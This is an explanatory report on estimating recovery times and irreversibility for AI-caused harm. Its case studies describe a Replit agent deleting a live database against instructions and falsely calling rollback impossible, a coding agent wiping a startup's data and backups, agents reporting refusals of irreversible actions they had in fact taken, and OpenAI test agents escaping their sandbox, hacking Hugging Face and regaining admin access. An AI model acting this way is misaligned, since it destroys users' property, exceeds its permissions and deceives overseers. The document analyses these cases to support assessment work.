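Stating *R* for different levels of effort has drawbacks too. It needs more data than most assessors have, and a law or form may allow only one answer. An assessor could also pick a convenient level of effort, just as someone might pick a convenient horizon. And effort can't always be added up. Doubling a budget may halve the time needed to train doctors, but it won't speed up a vote in a hostile parliament. Verbruggen warns that cost–benefit analysis fails for highly complex decisions, where the important trade-offs are not about money.

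The table compares the results for four of the cases.

| Case | Natural processes only | Any means | Ordinary repair | Stated by effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database with a backup | Never | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days with the usual staff |
| Database without any copy | Never | Never | Never | Never, at any level of effort |
| Loss of radiologists | Unclear | 2 years, with extreme spending | 30 years | 30 years with 100 places a year, 15 with 600 |
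| Private copies of a model | Never | Unknown | Never | No known effort would find them all |

For most purposes, it is best to give *R* at two or three levels of effort and say who would have to make each effort. If there is room for only one figure, it should be the one for ordinary repair, with the repair named, for example "irreversible over ten years at the present rate of training". Allowing "any means" is still a useful check, because if a loss has no recovery time even then, the assessor can stop calculating and record it as physically irreversible.

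However the assessor counts effort, recovery is complete only once the repair can stop. If false articles keep circulating and a company runs a filter that hides them, readers may see what they saw before the articles appeared, but the articles return as soon as the filter fails. Schleussner and colleagues describe a similar risk in plans to cool the planet artificially while warming exceeds 1.5 °C, which could commit people to several centuries of cooling and carbon removal. An assessor should record such a state as masked, and measure *R* to the day when someone could safely switch the filter off.

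### Relying on repairs that do not exist yet

Counting repair towards recovery gives people an excuse to cause damage now and put off repairing it. According to *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions*, for example, people increasingly discuss exceeding the temperature limit and removing carbon afterwards as a way to delay the costly move to a carbon-free economy, and politicians have good reason to like delay. Buhr and colleagues warn that people may call damaged ecosystems repairable to justify what they want to do anyway, and that such claims can override the scientific evidence.

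An AI developer can make the same argument, and the speed of progress in AI makes it sound more plausible. The developer might say that by 2035 a better system will teach the lost skills, track down the false articles and find new work for the clerks. A better system might do this, but 2035 is a hope rather than an estimate of *R*, because nobody can point to a process that would do it or measure its rate. Carbon removal, by contrast, already exists, although it removes only 2 million tonnes a year.

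When the damage is to people's ability to check AI, repair by better AI is itself hard to check. If a country has no radiologists left, a new system could perhaps train some from old scans and textbooks, but the people who could have judged whether it taught them correctly would be gone. The same problem applies to a future system that would restore public debate or rebuild a court's expertise. A repair that depends on the ability it is supposed to restore should count much less towards recovery than one that doesn't.

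Even a repair that works comes too late for some people. Schleussner and colleagues point to deaths from extreme heat during an overshoot, which later cooling does not undo. Likewise, new jobs for clerks by 2035 would not restore the house that one of them lost in 2029.

However, refusing to consider future repair could stop people from working on it. Schleussner and colleagues argue for building the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, in case the climate responds worse than expected. They also want emissions cut as fast as possible so that less removal is needed, and their plan does not allow anyone to emit more because the removal capacity exists.

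An assessor of AI can take the same approach. *R* should include only repairs that people have already carried out on roughly the required scale and that someone is able and willing to pay for. The assessor should list possible future repairs in a separate note, with the reasons for expecting them, and should not count them in favor of permitting a risky system. If an AI agent encrypts a company's files and the key is lost, the company should record the files as irrecoverable by present methods but keep the disks in case a later method can recover them.

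## Estimating the recovery time

Once an assessor has decided which repairs count, they still have to estimate *R*. Often nobody has watched the system recover fully, so the estimate has to come from the early stages of a recovery, a model or similar cases. The right method depends on how the system recovers.

### Recovery at a constant rate

In the simplest kind of recovery, as with a surplus of CFC-11, the same fraction of the remaining damage disappears each year. Let *x* be the damage left after *t* years, *x*₀ the damage at the start and λ (lambda) the recovery rate. Then

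d*x*/d*t* = −λ*x*, which gives *x* = *x*₀ e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

If the system counts as recovered when only a fraction ε of the damage is left, the recovery time *R* is ln(1/ε)/λ. For 95% recovery, ε is 0.05, so *R* is about 3/λ. A recovery rate of 0.1 per year gives a recovery time of about 30 years.

Two measurements are enough to estimate λ. Suppose a chatbot spreads a false story about a charity, and the share of people who trust the charity drops by 10 percentage points. A year later, the gap has narrowed to 8 points. λ is then ln(10/8), or 0.22 per year, and *R* is about 13 years. But if the second survey was off by one point, *R* could be 8 years (if the true gap was 7 points) or 28 years (if it was 9). *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on predicting sudden changes, warns that small or imperfect samples can distort estimated return rates.

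Early measurements are also misleading when several processes are at work. *Fluctuation Properties of Steady-State Langevin Systems* (Weiss, 2007) describes a model of El Niño in which sea temperatures across the Pacific influence one another. In such a model, different patterns of disturbance fade at different rates. Suppose half the damage from an AI failure fades at a rate of 1 per year and the other half at 0.02 per year. A third of the damage is gone after one year, so an assessor who assumed a single rate would estimate *R* at about 8 years. The true figure is 115 years, because only the slow half is left after the first few years.

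### Slower recovery near a threshold

A system often takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a threshold beyond which its present state would no longer be stable. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*. In an example from *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), the recovery rate is 3*s*² − 1, where *s* is the level at which the system settles. The rate falls from 2 at *s* = 1 to 0.08 at *s* = 0.6, so recovery takes 25 times as long. The rate reaches zero at about *s* = 0.58.

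How sharply recovery slows near a threshold depends on the type of threshold. According to *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), the recovery rate falls with the square root of the distance to a *fold*, the type that usually produces hysteresis. For several other types, the rate falls in proportion to the distance itself. If the distance shrinks to a quarter of its former value, the recovery time *R* doubles for a fold and quadruples for these other types.

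A court backlog is a simpler example of recovery slowing near a limit. Suppose a court can hear 100 appeals a month and receives 80 new ones. It clears a backlog of 200 in 10 months. If AI-written appeals raise the monthly total of new appeals to 98, the same backlog takes 100 months to clear, and at 100 it never clears. An assessor who relied on the court's past record would estimate *R* at 10 months in all three situations.

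However, slowing recovery is an unreliable warning. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) found no consistent slowing of recovery before roads froze. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that the usual signs of slowing can also appear when no threshold is near.

A single large shock can also push a system into a different state even if the system still recovers from small disturbances as fast as ever. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) explains the ecologist C. S. Holling's distinction between *engineering resilience*, the speed of recovery, and *ecological resilience*, the amount of disturbance a system can take without changing its function. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) describes a change in experimental settings that roughly doubled the recovery time of a warm climate state and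 halved its distance from the edge of stability. An assessor who has only one of these measurements can't work out the other. If a benefits office corrects isolated AI errors within a day, that is good evidence of how it handles isolated errors, but hardly any evidence of how it would handle a month in which half the decisions are wrong.

### Waiting to escape from a stable state

A system that has fallen into a second stable state doesn't drift back to the first. It is like a ball at the bottom of the wrong hollow, where a run of random pushes may eventually carry it over the ridge. The recovery time therefore depends on chance, and an assessor can at most estimate its average, called the *expected escape time*.

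Write τ (tau) for the waiting time and E[τ] for its average. Let Δ*U* be the height of the ridge above the bottom of the hollow, σ (sigma) the strength of the random pushes and *K* a number that depends on the shape of the landscape. If the pushes are small and frequent,

E[τ] ≈ *K* e<sup>2Δ*U*/σ²</sup>

The ridge height and the strength of the pushes are in the exponent, so small changes in either have enormous effects.

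In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) applies this formula to the law on human oversight of AI. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems. A client who buys expert work done with AI can't tell whether the provider still has staff who can do this. A provider can make its claim to have such staff believable by promising to pay several times the client's loss if the work fails, but only if courts will enforce that promise.

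English courts enforce a clause of this kind unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would recognise an interest in keeping human skills only where such promises distinguish capable providers from the rest. Whether they do depends on how large a promise people expect courts to enforce, so the expectation sustains itself. With Bauer's figures for England, there are two stable states, one in which people expect courts to enforce four times the loss and one in which they expect courts to enforce only the loss itself. The threshold between them is 1.77 times the loss.

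Suppose insurers stop covering these promises. If the gap in cover is short, expectations return to four. If it is deep and long enough to push them below 1.77, they fall to one and stay there even after the insurers return. Only a chance event, such as many firms revising their standard contracts at once, can then restore the old state.

Δ*U* is 0.099 in this model and *K* is 2.24. With σ at 0.10, the expected wait is about 800 million periods, where a period might be a year. With σ at 0.20, it is about 300 periods. Nobody has measured σ, so we can't tell from the model which estimate is closer.

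Bauer chose the model's main values to fit legal sources and did not estimate them from data, so the model is not evidence about how real courts behave. Bauer acknowledges that no court has yet decided whether keeping human skills is a legitimate interest. The waiting time runs only to the top of the ridge, and reaching the other state takes about twice as long on average. The formula also assumes many small pushes, whereas a single appeal court ruling could carry expectations over the ridge in a day.

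### A number for "substantially longer"

What does carry over from the model is a way of turning an expected recovery time into a chance of recovery. If the chance of escape is the same in every period, however long the system has already been stuck, then the chance of recovery within a horizon *H* is

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*H*/E[τ]</sup>

Bauer uses this formula to ask when a collapse is irreversible in practice, and sets the limit at a 10% chance of return. For *P* to be at most 0.1, *H*/E[τ] must be at most −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The expected recovery time must therefore be at least about 9.5 times the horizon. The IPCC gives no ratio for "substantially longer", and Bauer's limit is a reasoned way to choose one.

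| Expected recovery time divided by horizon | Chance of recovery within the horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 9.5 | 10% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

The first row is a good reason to require a margin. A state that lasts as long as the horizon on average will probably end before the horizon does. In the earlier example of an AI-assisted dictatorship, *R* was 300 years. If that were an average waiting time, a citizen with 50 years to live would have a 15% chance of seeing free elections again, which is low but not negligible.

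The 10% limit is still a choice. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system that could entrench a dictator might call an outcome reversible only if recovery is likely. A historian might reserve "irreversible" for outcomes with a chance of recovery below 1%.

The figure of 9.5 also applies only to sudden recoveries that could come at any time. Training new radiologists takes 30 years because courses are long and places are limited. If that schedule is right, the chance of having them all within 10 years is zero, although *R*/*H* is only 3. For a scheduled recovery, any ratio above 1 means that the system will not recover within the horizon, and a higher ratio only allows for errors in the estimate. If recovery happens at a constant rate, 27% of the damage is already gone by the horizon when *R*/*H* is 9.5. The assessor should therefore say which kind of recovery the ratio describes.

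### Discounted reachability

AI researchers have their own measure of how hard it is to get back to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop AI agents from causing needless damage while doing a task, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Earlier methods had required an agent to keep its starting state within reach. Krakovna and colleagues scored how reachable one state is from another:

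reachability = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sup>*N*</sup>]

*N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from the first state to the second, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and "max" means the score uses the best way available. With γ at 0.99, a state 100 steps away scores 0.37 and one 1,000 steps away scores about 0.00004. A state the agent can never reach scores 0.

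The discount works like the timescale of interest in the AR6 test. The factor 0.99<sup>*N*</sup> equals e<sup>−*N*/*H*</sup>, where the horizon *H* is about 100 steps, so the score depends on the ratio of recovery time to horizon. A larger γ means a longer horizon. At γ = 1 the horizon is infinite, and the score is the probability that the agent can ever get back. Unlike the IPCC's test, the measure counts recovery through the agent's own best efforts as well as recovery that happens while the agent does nothing.

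If a penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to one state, breaking one vase gets the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred, because either makes the original state unreachable. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, the average loss of reachability across all states compared with a baseline. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. With the simpler penalty, it pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could get it out. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and left the box movable.

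The choice of baseline also caused problems here. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with a relative-reachability penalty took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

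These tests took place in *grid worlds*, tiny simulations with a few dozen squares. The exact measure requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other. A database with only 30 yes-or-no fields has about a billion possible states, which make about a billion billion pairs. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that such measures require someone to observe the state of the environment, which isn't fully possible in the open-ended settings where advanced agents work.

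### Agents that judge or undo their own actions

Researchers have since developed the idea in two directions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still penalises side effects. It extends a measure, related to reachability, of how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, and it adjusts the size of the penalty while the agent works. Most recent work on agents that use software tools instead sorts actions into classes.

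In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) call an action reversible if another action exactly undoes it, and compensable if a further action leaves an acceptable result, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. They call it irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost is prohibitive, so the category includes both physical and practical irreversibility. *POLAR* (2026) gives each proposed action a graded score instead.

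Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They call a change "restorable" only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A leak is therefore not restorable, even if the agent deletes the document a minute later.

In their experiments, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for someone to sort out. Undoing an action can therefore become harder as people keep working, so an *R*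 measured right after the action may underestimate the recovery time a week later.

The labels are not yet dependable. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI system, and the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75. Some differences came from unstated assumptions about, for example, whether an outsider might have seen the change. None of the five classes specifies how long recovery takes, although a tool's record can include how long an undo still works.

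Other researchers have built an agent that returns both itself and its environment to an earlier checkpoint but remembers what went wrong (*AgentRewind*, 2026). Restoring the environment is the important part because, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out, correcting an agent's information does not undo the changes the agent has already made.

An agent's own report is weak evidence that nothing irreversible has happened. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found cases in which agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An assessor should check the database itself rather than rely on the agent's summary.

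### Harm that weakens the repairer

So far this section has treated the ability to repair as the same however bad the damage is, but some AI-caused harm could reduce that ability. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that copies details from old case records into new ones, so errors spread. Clerks find the errors by comparing records, which works less well as more records are wrong.

Let *x* be the share of records with errors, from 0 to 1. Errors spread at a rate of 0.2 per year. Clerks correct them at a rate of 0.5 per year when nearly all the records are sound, and that rate shrinks in proportion to the share of sound records, 1 − *x*. The damage then changes at the rate

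d*x*/d*t* = *x*(0.2 − 0.5(1 − *x*))

At *x* = 0.6, the clerks' rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as the rate at which errors spread. Below 0.6 the records recover, and above it errors spread until every record is wrong. In the table, the records count as recovered once the share with errors falls to 1%.

| Share of records with errors at the start | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 years |
| 0.30 | 14 years |
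| 0.50 | 19 years |
| 0.59 | 27 years |
| 0.60 or more | Never |

The recovery time gives little warning of the threshold. It is only 27 years at a starting share of 0.59 but infinite at 0.60. An assessor who measured recovery times at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and extended the trend would predict about 23 years at 0.65, but the office would never recover.

People can still change the outcome by intervening. If the office switches off the AI copying, the errors stop spreading and the clerks can recover even from *x* = 0.9 in about 14 years. If outside auditors correct a further 10% of the wrong records each year using their own sources, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Auditors who relied on the office's own records would help much less, because their work would get worse along with the clerks'.

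This model is invented, with numbers chosen for convenience, and real offices may have no such threshold. Bauer's insurance case is loosely similar, because restoring cover doesn't restore the expectations that its absence destroyed. In practice, the model gives assessors a reason to ask whether the people who would repair the damage depend on the thing that is damaged. If they do, recovery times from milder cases are not a safe guide to worse ones.

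### Losses with no recovery time

Philosophers who study existential risk include permanence in their definitions. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

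Neither definition includes a time horizon. If a dictatorship lasted 10,000 years and then ended with humanity's prospects intact, it would not be an existential catastrophe under either, although it would be irreversible on every horizon that governments use.

The two definitions also differ slightly on recovery. Bostrom's examples include a collapse from which people never recover, while Ord requires that they be unable to recover. A society that could rebuild with extraordinary effort but never does fits Bostrom's description better than Ord's.

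An assessor could enter human extinction in the IPCC's tests as an infinite *R*, like any other categorical loss, and treat it as the limiting case of ever slower recovery. Discounted reachability gives a similar result, since an unreachable state scores 0 whatever the discount. De Lara (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, calls a system resilient if some strategy can bring it back to normal after a disturbance. De Lara includes a "cemetery point", a state that the system never leaves, to cover cases in which the equations have no solution, but it could also reasonably represent extinction.

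But human extinction is not really a limiting case of slower and slower recoveries, such as an ice sheet regrowing in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years. After extinction, no recovery would be under way. The IPCC's definition starts with a system in a perturbed state, and humanity would no longer exist.

Assigning a recovery time to extinction also leads to absurd results. Another intelligent species might evolve after 50 million years. An assessor using the standard of functional equivalence could then enter 50 million years as *R* and call human extinction reversible over a billion years. It is better to say that the definition does not apply and record "no recovery time".

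Permanent loss of human control over AI is different because people would still exist and might regain control. The IPCC's definition does apply, and "permanent" is a forecast about *R* that needs its own argument. Suppose people have a 2% chance of regaining control each year. If that chance stays the same, the expected wait is 50 years and they will almost certainly succeed eventually. If it starts at 2% but halves every ten years, perhaps because the AI systems grow more capable and people lose the skills to manage without them, their chance of ever succeeding is only about 25%.

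In the first decade, people would have an 18% chance of regaining control if the yearly chance stayed constant and a 13% chance if it was falling. These figures are so close that watching for ten years would do little to show whether the loss was permanent. Anyone arguing about whether it would be permanent therefore has to explain why the yearly chance of recovery would keep shrinking, or what would stop it from shrinking.

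### Reporting a recovery time nobody has observed

An assessor can estimate a minimum recovery time even if nothing has recovered yet. Suppose 40 towns lost their newspapers to machine-written websites five years ago and none has a new paper. That makes 200 town-years without a recovery. Statisticians use a rule of thumb called the *rule of three* for such cases. If an event hasn't happened in *n* years of observation, its yearly rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rate here is therefore probably below 0.015, which means an expected recovery time of at least 67 years.

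Even with this result, the chance of a new paper in any one town within 25 years could be as high as 31%. To lower that upper bound to 10%, the assessor would need about 710 town-years without a recovery, or nearly 18 years of watching all 40 towns. The calculation assumes that the towns are independent and that the chance doesn't change over time. A new subsidy for local papers would change it and make the old observations nearly useless.

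The average recovery time is a bad summary when the system may never recover. If there is a 20% chance that a skill never returns and an 80% chance that it returns in 10 to 30 years, the average is infinite. It would still be infinite if the chance of no return were only 0.1%. The assessor should give the chance of no recovery separately from the range of recovery times for the other cases.

As with Greenland's ice, the estimate only needs to be precise enough to decide whether the state is irreversible. With a horizon of 10 years and a required ratio of 9.5, the assessor needs to know whether *R* is above or below 95 years. If the plausible range is 200 to 2,000 years, the state is irreversible over that horizon, and further research would not change the verdict. If the range is 40 to 400 years, the verdict is "undetermined", and the assessor can say what evidence would narrow the range.

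These invented entries show how the wording can reflect the evidence.

| Evidence | What to write |
|---|---|
| Many similar losses, most of them repaired | "Half recovered within 3 days and 95% within 2 weeks, in 60 earlier outages" |
| Similar losses, none repaired so far | "At least 67 years on average, if the chance of recovery stays constant" |
| A model with an unmeasured input | "Between 300 and 800 million years, depending on a figure nobody has measured" |
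| Expert judgement | "10 to 30 years if it returns, with a 20% chance that it never does" |
| No usable evidence | "Unknown. No sign of recovery after 4 years" |

If a form offers only "reversible" and "irreversible", the assessor must choose one even when *R* is unknown. The assessor should then note that the choice was a precaution or a presumption, so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement.

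## Three AI-caused changes classified

Accounts of AI-caused changes rarely state a recovery time, so an assessor has to work it out from dates and statements that may conflict. Three documented cases, which happened at very different speeds, illustrate this. A coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, a group of agents spent several days breaking into a company's systems, and an AI tool may have weakened doctors' skills within three months.

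In this section, a change counts as reversible if the ratio is below 1, irreversible if it is above 5, and borderline in between. Both limits are illustrative, since the IPCC sets none.

### A database deleted by a coding agent

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to change nothing for the time being, but it deleted his live database and then told him that he couldn't get the data back. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback "impossible in this case", but that he had found it did work.

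The well-known version of this story is therefore correct, although accounts differ on how the data was recovered. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, Lemkin rolled the database back against the agent's advice. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes him recovering the data manually. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Replit confirmed a restoration from backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", the usual term for a confident falsehood from an AI system. These accounts may all describe the same repair, since a manually started rollback restores an earlier saved copy.

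None of these accounts gives a time for the deletion or the repair. But Lemkin complained about the agent touching his production database and announced the successful rollback on the same date, so *R* was probably about a day or less.

An assessor who believed Replit's agent would have recorded the loss as physically irreversible, with no *R*. To check a claim that data cannot be recovered, an assessor can try to restore the data, preferably into a separate copy so that a failed attempt does no further damage. Replit's agent made the opposite mistake to the agents in *AgentAbstain*, which denied irreversible actions they had carried out.

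The times are better documented in a case from April 2026. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the production database and its backups in 9 seconds, with a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. The backups were lost too because they were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

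Crane posted his account on 25 April and dated the deletion to the previous afternoon. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates it to "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* recommends caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's explanation. This affects explanations of why the agent acted more than estimates of how long the service was down.

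The published repair times range from an hour to several weeks because they measure different things. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives an outage of 30 hours. ChatAI reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining in, but also that a full reconstruction would take weeks. The hour is counted from when Cooper got involved, which is too late to give *R*. The estimate of weeks may refer to the records that PocketOS had started to rebuild by hand.

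It is also unclear whether PocketOS lost any data permanently. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered. The OECD entry is dated three days after the deletion, so it may describe the situation before the recovery.

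The four choices are fairly easy here. The system is PocketOS's rental software, the variable is the share of its records that customers can use, and the baseline is the records just before the deletion. Only help from PocketOS and Railway counts. *C* is 9 seconds and *R* is 30 hours, so *R*/*C* is 12,000 and the loss is irreversible by the AR5 test. For a company looking a year ahead, *R*/*H* is about 0.003, so the loss is reversible by the AR6 test. These ratios are close to those of the invented database, and the tests give different results for the same reason.

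PocketOS's customers had less time than PocketOS did. A 30-hour outage that begins on a Friday afternoon lasts through most of Saturday. If a rental firm could hand over cars using paper notes for only 3 hours, *R*/*H* for that firm would be 10, and the loss would be irreversible by the AR6 test too.

Whether the loss was practically irreversible depends on whose help counts. Cooper stepped in after Crane's post, which ChatAI credits with 4.5 million views. Such help is hardly ordinary repair, and a startup whose post few people see can't count on it. Without Railway's help, PocketOS would have had to keep rebuilding what it could by hand. If that took three weeks and the company could survive for only three days without its records, *R*/*H* would be 7. The same nine-second incident would then have caused a practically irreversible loss, and PocketOS might never have recovered some records.

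Most of *R* in this case may have been waiting. If the outage ended when Cooper restored the data, PocketOS spent about 29 of the 30 hours finding out what had happened and reaching someone who could fix it. In the formula *R*(*e*) = *L* + *W*/*e*, *L* would be about 29 hours and *W*/*e* about one hour. PocketOS could have shortened its recovery far more by arranging an emergency contact at Railway in advance than by hiring more engineers to rebuild records.

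After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation between development and live databases, along with improvements to rollback. The separation makes such a deletion less likely, and better rollback shortens *R*.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and published a technical report in August.

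| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | First attacker action that Hugging Face could reconstruct |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Last reconstructed action, at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and its first repairs |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses the link publicly |
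| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 27 | A post-mortem reveals how much Hugging Face has rebuilt |

The first difficulty is deciding when *C* begins. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July and gives a *C* of 4.5 days. But the agents spent the first stage working through other parties' systems. In its August report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production systems to 11–13 July, which makes *C* 2.6 days at most. Both figures are correct, but the shorter one covers only the damage to Hugging Face rather than the whole campaign.

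Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before OpenAI contacted it. This kept the disturbance short, since OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the intrusion until a week after the last action.

The intrusion changed several things at once, with very different recovery times, so each needs its own variable.

According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster. The variable is the number of machines an intruder might still control, and the baseline is zero. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that by 16 July the company had closed the original weakness, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. For the machines Hugging Face knew about, *R* was therefore at most about 3 days.

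The full rebuild was much larger. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, Red Sky Alliance's repost of a news article about the incident's post-mortem. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the post-mortem on 27 July with Hugging Face's input. If the rebuild was complete by then, *R* was at most 14 days.

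Responders did much of this rebuilding as a precaution. The agents had scattered code from their security test across the systems, and responders struggled to tell it from genuine *rootkits*, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about. Some of those machines may never have been under an intruder's control. But a machine isn't much use if its owner can't trust it, so it makes sense to count the time spent replacing it.

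The help counted includes Hugging Face's staff, outside forensic specialists and AI. When the staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safeguards that couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers blocked their requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and by Hugging Face's account did in hours what would usually take days. A company without such a model might have taken longer, so *R* could be quite different for two victims of identical attacks.

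With *C* at 4.5 days, *R*/*C* is about 0.7 for the machines known to be compromised and 3.1 for the full rebuild. With *C* at 2.6 days, the ratios are 1.2 and 5.4. By the AR5 test, the damage to the machines ranges from not irreversible to barely irreversible, depending on when *C* starts and which machines have to recover. By the AR6 test, the damage is reversible whichever dates the assessor picks, because *R*/*H* is at most 0.04 for a company looking a year ahead.

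**The credentials.** Agents also took passwords and digital keys that Hugging Face's services used. Restoring the old keys would let the intruder in again, so recovery here means restoring their function, which is to admit only those who have permission. By 16 July Hugging Face had replaced the affected keys and begun a wider replacement as a precaution. OpenAI's investigators later found stolen credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This is useful evidence because it ties Hugging Face's statement to another company's independent finding.

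A year is too long a horizon for stolen keys. The agents found a batch of users' credentials on 10 July and were extracting information from production systems on the 11th, so one leak can lead to the next within about a day. With *H* at one day, *R*/*H* for the affected keys is up to 3, which is borderline. Replacing stolen keys in three days is quick by the standards of most office work, but an automated intruder could do a lot of harm in that time.

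**The information.** OpenAI reports that agents downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's source code. They also reached three partial datasets with solutions to CyberGym, a set of security problems for testing AI. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, wrote for the SANS Institute in July that Hugging Face said no user data was taken. That statement came before OpenAI's technical report, so either it left out the copied rows or the rows did not belong to a user.

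If the baseline is that only authorised people have ever read the source code, the loss is physically irreversible and has no *R*, because nobody can undo the fact that someone else has read it.

If recovery means functional equivalence, it is possible for some of the information. Test solutions matter because they let someone cheat, and researchers can write new problems. Stolen source code becomes less useful as the company rewrites it. An assessor could estimate how long each takes to stop mattering. This doesn't work for a person's medical history or private messages, because nobody can replace them.

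OpenAI has locked the research model in restricted storage, which prevents anyone from running it but doesn't retrieve the information its agents sent elsewhere. Some agents returned results through public text-sharing sites and published others in public collections on Hugging Face. The companies can delete the copies they find, but they can't show that nobody else saved one first. They could therefore check and defend a claim that no known copies remain, but not a claim that the information is secure again.

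An incident at OpenAI shows how easily someone can declare recovery too soon. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, so it took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It made further fixes and resumed its security tests on 7 July. An assessor might have recorded a recovery time of two days, but on 8 July agents again got onto the internet through the same kind of service.

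On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access once more. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and started a complete rebuild of the affected cluster. Each earlier repair had dealt with the damage OpenAI could see, but the leftover keys were also part of the perturbed state, so recovery was not complete while an agent could still use them.

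The evidence on repair is weaker than the evidence on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the incident in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. Hugging Face's repairs mostly came later, so their dates come from the company or from a post-mortem that its team reviewed. The company had an obvious interest in appearing to recover quickly, but it also disclosed the embarrassing fact that it had to rebuild a third of its infrastructure.

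The account also changed over time. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it did not know which model was behind it and was still checking whether customers' data was affected, so an assessment from that day could not have been final. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that a dated correction preserves what the organisations knew and why their account changed. Assessors should date their verdicts on recovery for the same reason.

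### Doctors who examine patients without AI after using it

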